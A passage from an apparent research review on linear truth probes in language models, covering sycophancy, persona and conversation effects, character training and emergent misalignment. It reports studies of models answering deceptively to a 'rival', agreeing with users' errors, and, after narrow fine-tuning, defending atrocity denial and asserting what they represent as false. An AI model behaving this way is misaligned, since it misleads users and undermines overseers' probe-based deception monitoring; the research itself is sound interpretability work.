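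Once a network has a truth direction, further training doesn't easily destroy it. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted once to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, still separated true from false statements in 15 models derived from it, with scores between 0.94 and 1.00. Despite these scores, when the threshold was set so that the probe accepted only 1% of false statements, it identified just half of the true ones in the typical model. Probes also still fail on more specialised material. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that switching between formal and informal language did little harm to probes' performance on medical questions, but negation and a change of source made it worse.

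### Sycophancy and post-training

The poor transfer to sycophantic lies seems to arise partly in post-training. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers penalized large probe coefficients more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models.

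The explanation needs more support, because sycophancy can fall sharply while probe transfer barely changes. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) trained two small models to be less sycophantic. Sycophancy fell by 93% in one and 46% in the other, but probe transfer between sycophancy and factual falsehood changed by no more than 0.05.

Pandey also disputes that sycophancy has its own mechanism. Each attention layer contains several *attention heads* that work separately. In 12 models from five companies, Pandey ranked the heads by how strongly they responded to the difference between true and false statements, and again by how strongly they responded to whether a user's opinion was right or wrong. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, whereas chance would produce an overlap of about one head per model. This is compatible with the poor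 transfer that Ying and colleagues found, because the same heads can add different vectors to the residual stream in different situations. A model could therefore detect errors with one set of components but record them in several directions, in which case looking only at directions would make the model seem more divided than it is.

### Signals that a probe can read but the model may not use

General and specific truth directions also had different effects when used to steer a model. Ying and colleagues gave Llama 8B 1,024 factual questions, added truth directions to its activations at layer 15, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which is an increase of about 5% in the ratio itself. The general direction lowered the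 logarithm by 0.07. These effects are tiny, and steering mostly changed how confident the model was on questions it already answered correctly.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction might be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. That can't be literally true of the directions they tested, because they erased the general direction before looking for specific ones. The specific ones are therefore perpendicular to it and can't add up to it. Their other explanation is more convincing, which is that the general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy damaged the answers even more.

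If the network doesn't use the general signal, that signal fails Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use and isn't a belief by the definition adopted earlier. It may still help someone monitor a model for deception, because it can be accurate even if the network doesn't use it.

However, a weak response to steering doesn't prove that a signal is unused. A good probe gives little weight to noisy dimensions, even those that carry information about truth. Suppose that truth changes the activations by (1, 1), but that for other reasons the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. The best probe is then about (1, 0.01), and adding it to the activations changes the first number as truth does but barely changes the second. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared steering along a range of directions between the best probe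 and the difference of averages, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked best nearer the difference of averages than the probe in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The directions that Ying and colleagues used also came from classifiers, so their experiment probably understates how much the network relies on truth signals.

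Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B, a small open model, gave a false answer in place of a true one. Erasing the direction of a truth probe never restored the true answer, while erasing the direction for the false word restored it 11 times. The probe was only 77% accurate, so erasing the direction of a better one might have had more effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could read the truth perfectly in a model that always answered a "rival" falsely, but steering along the probe's direction never produced a true answer in 1,000 trials at any strength.

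On the other side, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards to the residual stream and to single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, coherence was moderate, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. The models met the uniformity standard when the probes were trained on diverse data, but those probes may have combined several signals rather than found one. The results were most encouraging for single heads. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including those that define a belief by its role.

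A network may also use a truth signal for some tasks but not others. When Pandey switched off the attention heads involved in both sycophancy and factual falsehood in Gemma 2 2B, the model agreed with users' mistakes 81% of the time, up from 28%, but its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The model had evidently relied on those heads to contradict users, and used something else to judge whether a statement was true.

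## How the conversation changes what a model marks as true

Most of the probes so far were tested on statements alone or after one fixed instruction. Independence from role requires a statement's truth score to stay about the same when the surrounding text changes. Some changes in the score are harmless, because the surrounding text can be evidence about the statement. "The children are wet" is more likely to be true once someone has said that the children are playing in water, so its score would rise even in a model with one coherent set of beliefs.

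### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much a preceding sentence changes a truth reading. They gave models of 7 and 13 billion parameters a premise followed by a hypothesis, such as the two sentences about the children, which describe a picture the model can't see. Other examples came from school science. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there support the hypothesis that New York's shortest days are in December and contradict the hypothesis that they are in June.

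Their main measure is the *premise effect*:

PE = p(H after Q) − p(H)

Here p is the probe's probability that the hypothesis H is true, and Q is the premise. The probe's *premise sensitivity* is the average size of this effect, ignoring its sign. Schouten and colleagues fitted a probe in Llama 2 7B to science answers without premises. Its average probability was 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after premises supporting the answer, and 0.24 after premises contradicting it.

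A sensible reader would also judge a claim differently after reading a relevant premise, but the probe's reading shifted about as much with text that should have made no difference. Replacing the premise with random characters shifted the reading by 1.04 times the premise effect, and an unrelated sentence shifted it by 0.90 times. For a probe fitted on examples with premises, these ratios fell to 0.52 and 0.58, partly because the premise effect grew. A changed reading therefore doesn't by itself show that a model's belief has changed.

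Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises "incorrect". The label would make no difference to a model that relied on its own assessment of where New York is. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, an open model, the label made more difference after training to follow instructions than before. This suggests such training makes a model more likely to treat earlier statements in a conversation as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment.

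Llama 2 13B evidently uses the truth direction when inferring what follows from a premise, so the shifts aren't just a quirk of the probe. When the researchers pushed a premise's activations towards "false" along this direction, the hypotheses the premise supported also moved towards "false", by up to about ten percentage points, and the ones it contradicted moved towards "true".

Context can also rotate the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters support and refute the same statement, with and without a relevant passage. They defined the truth vector as the difference between the activations for the true reply and the false one. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers, but never pointed in exactly the same direction.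 The angle between them was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. The difference between these two cases is more informative than the angles themselves, since ordinary angles can mislead.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked truth readings through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They added each yes-or-no question to the end of a conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No". They recorded the activations on that single word, so they could compare both answers, including the one the model wouldn't have chosen. They fitted a probe to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with nothing else in the context.

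In a preliminary experiment, a short conversation came before the questions. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for reversed answers. The model agreed, then denied that the Fortune 500 are American companies and said that the Earth is larger than the Sun. After the announcement, the gap between the probe's scores for right and wrong answers to new questions shrank. Over the two examples the gap reversed, and by the end the probe scored the wrong answers as factual. A probe for ethics also reversed, and both results appeared in Qwen3 14B as well.

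Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the probe was detecting something closer to the reply the situation calls for, which normally matches the truth because post-training rewards factual answers. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that Gemma now thinks the Earth is larger than the Sun.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* constructs an exact case of this ambiguity. A model has to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to one is identical to a probe fitted to the other. In conversations with rivals, the two always differ, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer must add up to one. For a version of Gemma 2 9B trained by reward to play this game, a probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the truth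 when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the second probe may only have read a retained copy of it.

Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy. They refitted their probe on general questions from both the empty context and opposite day, labelling the true answers as true in both. Ying and colleagues had instead labelled their pretence set by what the user expected. Both fits succeeded, so a linear probe can follow either the truth or the expected reply, depending on the labels.

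### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then tested the refitted probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, which a language model wrote for the study, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras (centres of energy in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers presented the replies as Gemma's own.

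They summarised the readings with a *margin score*:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

In this formula, φ(q, a) is the probe's raw score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound in a vacuum, the question contributes 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1, it contributes −2. A margin near zero can mean that the probe no longer distinguishes the answers, whereas a strongly negative one means that it still distinguishes them but ranks them in the wrong order. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, which is useful because the consciousness conversation somewhat lowered the scores of all answers to questions on its topic.

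The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. The margin for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), fell below zero in both. This inversion appeared about a third of the way through the network, where a probe could first read factuality reliably, and persisted through the later layers.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the share that were correct.

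| Questions about | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

A confused model would have answered about half of the chakra questions correctly. Gemma scored zero, which means it consistently answered as a believer would. The chakra result is the stronger evidence of the two, because the researchers' scoring needs a settled answer and people disagree about whether a model could have experiences.

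The division between general and topical questions isn't sharp. Accuracy on identity questions, such as "Are you a large language model?", fell from 90% to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model called itself a god. The effect seems to extend to any question related to the conversation.

By the test described earlier for Aristotle, these results are evidence against independence from role. The probe's readings on chakras inverted, while the same probe still worked on general facts at the same point in the conversation.

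### Stories, arguments and corrections

A strange idea changes the readings less when it appears in a story than when the model itself asserts it. Lampinen and colleagues tested conversations in which the user asks for a story and the model supplies one. After a story about a civilisation living inside the Sun, the readings hardly moved. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious moved them more, but still much less than the conversation about consciousness did.

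In another test, two copies of Gemma argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. The researchers also extended the one-sided chakra conversation with an exchange in which the user reveals that the model is being evaluated and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The chakra readings then moved a good part of the way back, though the margin didn't become clearly positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts shrank, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

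Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-playing rather than a more fundamental change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. The swings in the argument support this interpretation, because a lasting change in belief wouldn't reverse with every speaker. They also point out that the readings inverted in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation. This is weaker support, because a model has no memory of writing its earlier replies beyond the text in its context. Any explanation would therefore predict similar results whether or not the model wrote the replies itself.

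Larger versions of Gemma 3 changed more. The 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but somewhat weaker inversions, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it follows long conversations less well. In the previous section, a truth signal carried over between subjects more reliably in larger models. If Gemma is typical, though, what larger models mark as true also depends more on the conversation.

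The effect of steering can also change with the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations just before the answer. Adding it made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" in an empty context, but more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras after the chakra conversation. The direction kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

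### A one-sentence political persona

Such shifts can occur without a long conversation. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) gave models, mostly Llama 3.1 8B, the system prompts "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" and "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They first looked at the associations between words. They built an axis from "bad" to "good" by averaging the differences between the activations for ten pairs of opposed words. They built 32 other axes the same way, including one from "conservative" to "liberal", and placed 9,493 common words on them.

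Without a system prompt, a word's position between "conservative" and "liberal" was unrelated to its position between "bad" and "good" (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (r = 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were (r = 0.79). Most associations stayed the same under both personas. For example, "lawyer" remained close to "attorney".

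The changes went beyond each side's opinion of itself. Under the conservative persona, "hard" lay closer to "good" than "soft" did, but under the liberal one both words were about equally close to it. To check whether these differences match real political language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simple word models from scratch, some on 69 million tokens of liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and others on the same amount of conservative text. For each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the similarity in the conservative condition from the similarity in the liberal one. The differences in Llama correlated with those in the word models at 0.67, and the average over eight language models was 0.64. A single sentence therefore changed a model's associations much as training on one side's texts would have.

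The new associations also affected what the model did. Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama along one axis, such as towards "hard", while it rated words on another, such as "good" or "bad". Under each persona, the resulting shifts in its ratings correlated more strongly with that persona's own associations (r = 0.59 for the liberal and 0.74 for the conservative) than with the opposite persona's (0.44 and 0.57). Where the two personas' associations differed, the shifts tended to differ in the same direction (r = 0.69).

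The results so far concern attitudes, such as a favorable view of "liberal", rather than factual beliefs. To study truth, the researchers fitted three kinds of probe to uncontroversial statements drawn from Wikipedia, with no system prompt. One pair of statements described *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a science fiction film (true) and as a romantic comedy (false). The probes were 94% to 99% accurate on new statements and remained accurate under both personas, except for one kind that fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

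Contested claims, on subjects such as election integrity and climate change, gave different results. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the standard linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% without a persona and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median fell well below 50% for all three kinds of probe. Claims that conservatives usually endorse scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, but the probes still marked many of them as untrue. This matches the model's behaviour, since it rarely denied climate change even under the conservative persona.

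Moral judgments changed more. For actions that conservatives usually accept, morality probes gave a median probability of being acceptable of 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the kind of probe.

Both this study and that of Lampinen and colleagues found that the conversation changes what a model marks as true on disputed matters, while its marking of ordinary facts stays stable. The argument from many viewpoints would predict this, since the people who wrote the training text disagree about elections and chakras but hardly about the genre of a Kubrick film.

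Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that a persona changes how a model's representations relate to one another, rather than just adding a direction to a fixed set of them. They don't say that the model's beliefs change, and they leave open whether a better probe could work under every persona. Their probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. Sturgeon and colleagues, who found little change under historical personas, read the end of each statement in the user's turn instead.

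### Three explanations of a shifted reading

Suppose a probe marks "chakras are real" as false before a conversation and true after it. The model's belief may have changed, but only for that conversation. The model may instead be representing what its character believes, as a novelist does, while keeping its own view. Or the probe may have been tracking the expected answer, meaning the reply that suits the situation, and never belief. These explanations make different predictions.

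| Test | The model's belief changes | The model represents the role's belief | The probe tracks the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the probe on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ | The reading still shifts | The reading still shifts, unless the cases also separate the truth from the speaker's opinion | The reading stops shifting |
| Look for a second signal that keeps the old verdict and influences behaviour | None | Present | No prediction |
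| Set a task outside the role that depends on the claim | The model relies on the new claim | The model relies on the old verdict | No prediction |

The answer a model is expected to give is easy to find in its activations. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively. Under the deceptive instruction, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes on activations from just before the answer could predict the "True" or "False" that each instruction called for. A truth probe fitted at that point can therefore easily pick up the coming reply instead of whether the statement is true. This may also apply to the truth directions that Poulis and colleagues found after asking whether a statement was correct. Those directions were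 very similar however the question was worded.

A probe can score perfectly on ordinary conversations whether it tracks the truth or the answer the model is expected to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes two probes for Llama 3.1 8B that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with a rival, one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986. Kozlowski and colleagues used probes trained only with an empty system prompt, where the truth and the expected answer agree, so those probes' slanted readings could come from tracking the expected answer.

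That explanation accounts less well for the chakra readings, because the refitted probe had learned to mark the truth even when the user asked for its opposite. But the refit could not show whether the probe tracked the truth or what the speaker believes. The refitting data came from opposite day, when the speaker says that the Earth is larger than the Sun without meaning it, and from an empty context, when the speaker means what it says. In both, the true answer was also the one the speaker sincerely accepts. The chakra conversation was the first to separate the two, because its speaker is sincere but wrong, and the probe's readings matched the speaker's belief. This favours an explanation in terms of belief, either the model's or the character's, though the probe was refitted on only one game and may have learned only to correct for that game.

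A better refit would train the probe on statements from many sincere speakers who are wrong, such as a flat-earther and an eighteenth-century doctor, with each statement labeled by whether it is true. If the new probe's outputs stayed steady through the chakra conversation, the truth would still be readable from the model during that conversation, though researchers would also have to show that the model relies on that information.

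Some evidence supports a real change of belief. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases in which a model confidently misjudged its own answers. Probes fitted to detect correct answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. A probe that measures belief should rank them this way, although it is an error for a probe meant to detect correct answers. An inverted reading on chakras could therefore accurately reflect a change in the model's verdict.

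How a network learns about truth may also explain why context has so much influence. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed in a one-layer network that a truth signal can arise because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A network that learned this way would predict more falsehoods after a run of them, as on opposite day. To explain the chakra conversation, the network would also have to track reliability by subject, since it didn't start to predict errors about physics. That is plausible, because many real authors are reliable on some subjects and wrong about others.

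On present evidence, the best explanation of the chakra and consciousness readings is that they reflect what the model's role believes. This accounts for why the readings swing when the model argues two sides, and why they change little when it tells a story, where it is the narrator and not the character. But the readings would swing in the same way if the model itself held each belief for one turn. Under the definition adopted earlier, the two explanations differ in whether the model relies on the claim in tasks that don't ask about it. Neither Lampinen and colleagues nor Kozlowski and colleagues tested that.

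Such a task would have to keep the model in its role. After the chakra conversation, a user might ask Gemma to divide a clinic's budget between treatments, without mentioning chakras or asking it to check its earlier replies. A request that sounds like a test could end the role-play, as the added evaluation partly did. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that even their short factual questions may have changed the role the model was playing.

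## Whether a model that plays a character comes to share its beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the claims it makes in character. They used both truth probes and tests of behaviour, and compared characters set by a prompt with characters created by training. Their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, played ten historical figures, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

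### Darwin and the aether

Victorian physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. Charles Darwin would have accepted the false statement that the aether transmits light, but he would have rejected the false statement that the Sun orbits the Earth. If a model playing Darwin marked both statements as truer than before, the role might only have made the model worse at telling true statements from false ones. If it marked only the aether statement as truer, the change would match Darwin's opinions.

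For each character, Sturgeon and colleagues used 120 falsehoods that the character's era believed and 120 on matching topics that the character would have rejected. They also collected truths that the character would have accepted and truths that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, accepted that species evolve by natural selection but would have rejected continental drift. A model that fully adopted Darwin's outlook should therefore mark continental drift as less true and the aether, which his era believed in, as more true.

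### From a prompt to character training

The three lighter methods were a system prompt, biographical questions and answers, and fine-tuning on replies in character. The model identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning. With 32 biographical facts, it did so only 50% of the time on average, because it recognised famous figures far more often than obscure ones. So if truth readings barely move under a prompt or fine-tuning, the model's failure to take on the role is not the reason.

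AI companies use a more intensive method, *character training*, to shape the personality of their default assistants. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presented the first open version. The method starts from a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A second model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then adjusts the weights of the model in training to make the in-character answers more likely and the others less likely. Finally, the model generates thousands of conversations with itself and reflections on its own character, and is trained on them. In models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, characters trained this way withstood attempts to make them break character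 better than prompted ones did. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a constitution for each of their historical characters.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. Afterwards, 6% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before. This model doesn't play a historical figure, so they tested it on falsehoods in 13 other categories. These include denial of historical atrocities, praise for their perpetrators, conspiracy theories and, as a control, plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany".

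### A calibrated probe and two tests of commitment

Raw probe scores from different models aren't comparable, because training can move all of them up or down. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescaled each raw score s as

r = (s − F) / (T − F)

where F and T are the same model's average scores for false and true reference statements. An average falsehood gets 0 and an average truth gets 1. If F is −2 and T is 3, a raw score of −1 becomes 0.2. The *lift* of a falsehood is its value of r in the trained model minus its value in the original. Training can also rotate the truth direction, so they fitted a new probe to each trained model.

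The behavioural tests come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which studied how deeply models believe false facts that researchers have given them. One such fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, two tasks in which the fact matters but nobody asks about it. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

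Sturgeon and colleagues used a shorter version. They wrote the false claim into the conversation as the model's own reply, then either challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on it. Claude judged whether the model defended the claim and whether its follow-up answer was consistent with it. The follow-up question is a weaker test of belief than the smart oven test, because the model may only be staying consistent with the reply already in the conversation.

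### Results for Llama 3.3 70B

| Training | Lift (0 = false, 1 = true) | Claims defended | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned characters | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 at layer 30, +0.20 at layer 56 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 at layer 56 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts don't all measure the same thing. Sturgeon and colleagues don't say which layer the +0.05 comes from. Their figures for character training are differences between falsehoods that people of the era believed and matched falsehoods they didn't. The +0.12 that they compare with the other results comes from layer 30, where the original model's probe did no better than chance on statements inside a chat. The +0.28 covers only the two categories that rose most, denial of atrocities and praise for the people responsible for them.

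A fairer comparison uses layer 56 throughout and subtracts any change in control statements. With these adjustments, the lift is within 0.04 of zero for fine-tuned characters, +0.20 for character training and +0.27 for emergent misalignment. The order is the same as before, but the gap between character training and emergent misalignment is much smaller.

Character training was also the only way of inducing a character that clearly lowered probe scores for truths the character's era rejected, such as continental drift. At layer 56, these scores fell by 0.15 relative to those for truths the era accepted. The drop didn't appear when Sturgeon and colleagues used the original model's probe, but it is more credible because the character-trained models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

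The study also reports a *protection gap*, which, unlike lift, uses raw scores. Putting the model in character lowered the scores of every kind of statement, true or false. The gap is how much less scores fell for falsehoods that people of the era believed than for the matched falsehoods. Under a system prompt, for example, scores at layer 30 fell by 0.91 for the era's own falsehoods and by 1.88 for the matched ones, a gap of 0.97. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for system prompts, 0.93 for fine-tuning, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for 32 biographical facts.

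On the calibrated scale, the era's falsehoods scored 0.43 in the fine-tuned models, and truths the era accepted scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so a gap of 0.93 doesn't mean that the aether moved almost all the way from false to true. Part of the gap also has little to do with the particular character. At layer 30, facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts about the other characters 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts about 0.35.

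### What it means when a model stands by a claim

An emergently misaligned model defends many of its claims, but that isn't good evidence that it believes them. The 56% in the table covers all 13 categories, and the model often defended false claims even in the control categories, where the probe readings rose by only 0.01. It defended only 35% of true statements. A model that defends plain errors more readily than truths has probably learned to defend whatever falsehood it has just stated. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged its claim that Pol Pot's evacuation of cities was reasonable, it said it could see the other view and then repeated the claim almost word for word. They acknowledge that the test measures a general rigidity in these models.

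Backing down is also ambiguous evidence of what the model believes. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim. But its system prompt describes Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down was in character. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned characters defended 65% of the truths their era accepted. They also tended to defend claims that the probe scored higher, with the defence rate rising from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one standard deviation above it.

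To check whether the amount of training explained the results, Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model to play Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, as many as the medical model had received. The Lovelace model showed a lift of +0.17 and defended 3% of its claims, compared with +0.44 and 46% for emergent misalignment, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. However, the main comparison gave a lift of +0.28 for emergent misalignment with the same number of examples, so the exact sizes of these lifts are unreliable.

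The Lovelace model's probe lift is close to the +0.20 from character training, but it gave up nearly every claim, while the character-trained models defended most of theirs. So something besides what the probe measures must influence whether a model stands by a claim. In character training, it may be the thousands of texts in which the model describes who it is.

### How far the truth direction turns

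Sturgeon and colleagues also measured the cosine between the truth direction before and after training. At layer 56, it was 0.82 for fine-tuned characters, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for character training. Character training therefore turned the direction further than emergent misalignment did, even though it produced a smaller lift. They suggest that emergent misalignment goes deeper than fine-tuned characters, but they compare its 0.58 with a cosine of 0.97 for fine-tuned characters at layer 30. Ordinary cosines can also mislead, as the earlier comparison of probes showed.

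Scoring the trained models with the original model's probe is more informative. The lift for denial of atrocities rose from 0.29 to 0.48, so those claims moved along the original truth direction. For character training, the lift fell from 0.20 to 0.04, but it was 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction and recalculated the 0 and 1 points for the trained model. Character training evidently moves the era's beliefs towards "true", but the size of the shift depends heavily on this calibration.

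### A new worldview or another role

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that the model already learned a Darwin character in pretraining, and that prompts and light fine-tuning select this character without changing what the model holds true. They think emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview, because it changes associations between harm, authority and truth that are less tied to any one character. The best evidence is that training on medical advice raised the scores for denying atrocities. Training another model on insecure code had a similar but weaker effect.

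Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found evidence for a different explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The fine-tuned model wrote wrong answers in these subjects, but it still gave true answers higher probability when it had to choose between options.

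They then taught the model false versions of 12 news events, one at a time. Misalignment was highest when the probe still favoured the true version after training (r = 0.96). This suggests that models become misaligned when they learn to assert what they still represent as false, even without a change of worldview.

Both results could be right, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in the claims they trained models on, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured belief in claims outside the training data. A model trained to state claims it represents as false might come to play a dishonest character. In the wrong-answer experiments, dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased more than other traits in the activations. Such a character would stand by an error about the capital of Germany, as the medical model apparently does.

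Dishonesty alone doesn't explain why the probe readings rose for denial of atrocities but didn't change for capital cities. The pattern would make sense if the model had adopted the role of an extremist who sincerely denies the Holocaust but knows that Paris is the capital of France. The chakra readings in the previous section also seemed to reflect what the speaker sincerely accepts. On this interpretation, a model with emergent misalignment has also adopted a role, which training has made its default. Sturgeon and colleagues' data can't distinguish adopting a role from a change in the model's own view of history.

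Differences in the length of training answers can also distort comparisons between kinds of training. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on harmful and harmless financial advice. About 40 harmless examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and further harmful training then had little effect. But the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. Sturgeon and colleagues used the same number of examples and the same training settings for Lovelace and the medical model, but that doesn't rule out effects of length or style.

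They also acknowledge that the probe may measure something different when applied to the era's beliefs, because the aether theory is a plausible falsehood and "Paris is in Japan" is not. As a check, they fitted a second probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of the era believed from those they didn't. It was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. Removing the second probe's direction from the activations left 61% of the lift from character training in Llama, so most of the lift wasn't just a signal for what people of the era believed.

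### Why prompts changed truth readings in other studies

A prompt can change which statements a probe marks as true in Llama 3.3 70B, as Slocum and colleagues showed. For each false fact, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. Except for the most absurd facts, their probe at layer 35 then usually marked the false version as true and the true version as false. The prompted model also used the false facts in tasks such as programming an oven, though it often gave them up when challenged.

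| Study | What the context does | Claims | Where the probe reads | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Describes a historical figure | Settled today | End of the statement, in the user's turn | Small |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Names a political side | Settled and contested | Just before the reply | Contested claims shift |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Has the model voice unusual views | General facts and the conversation's topic | The model's "Yes" or "No" | Claims on the topic shift |
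| Slocum and colleagues | Argues for one false fact | That fact | End of a proposed answer | Most facts shift |

The explanation that follows is an inference from comparing these studies, and none of them tested it directly.

A probe's result probably depends on which token it reads. At the end of a user's statement, the model has only processed a claim, whereas just before its reply it is preparing what to say in character. Kozlowski and colleagues found that a political persona changed the associations between concepts about half as much when they averaged over all tokens after the system prompt as when they used only the last token. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's own turn, as Slocum and colleagues had, so token position can't explain the whole disagreement.

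A persona's effect also depends on whether a claim is settled. In the studies by Kozlowski and Lampinen and their colleagues, readings for ordinary facts largely stayed the same, while those for disputed claims moved. Models' answers show a similar contrast. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models and found that personas reduced their ability to tell true headlines from false ones by at most 9%. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to judge evidence about gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's side. However, Ghosh found that readings shifted when models played a scholar of 1500, even though modern science has settled most of what such a scholar got wrong.

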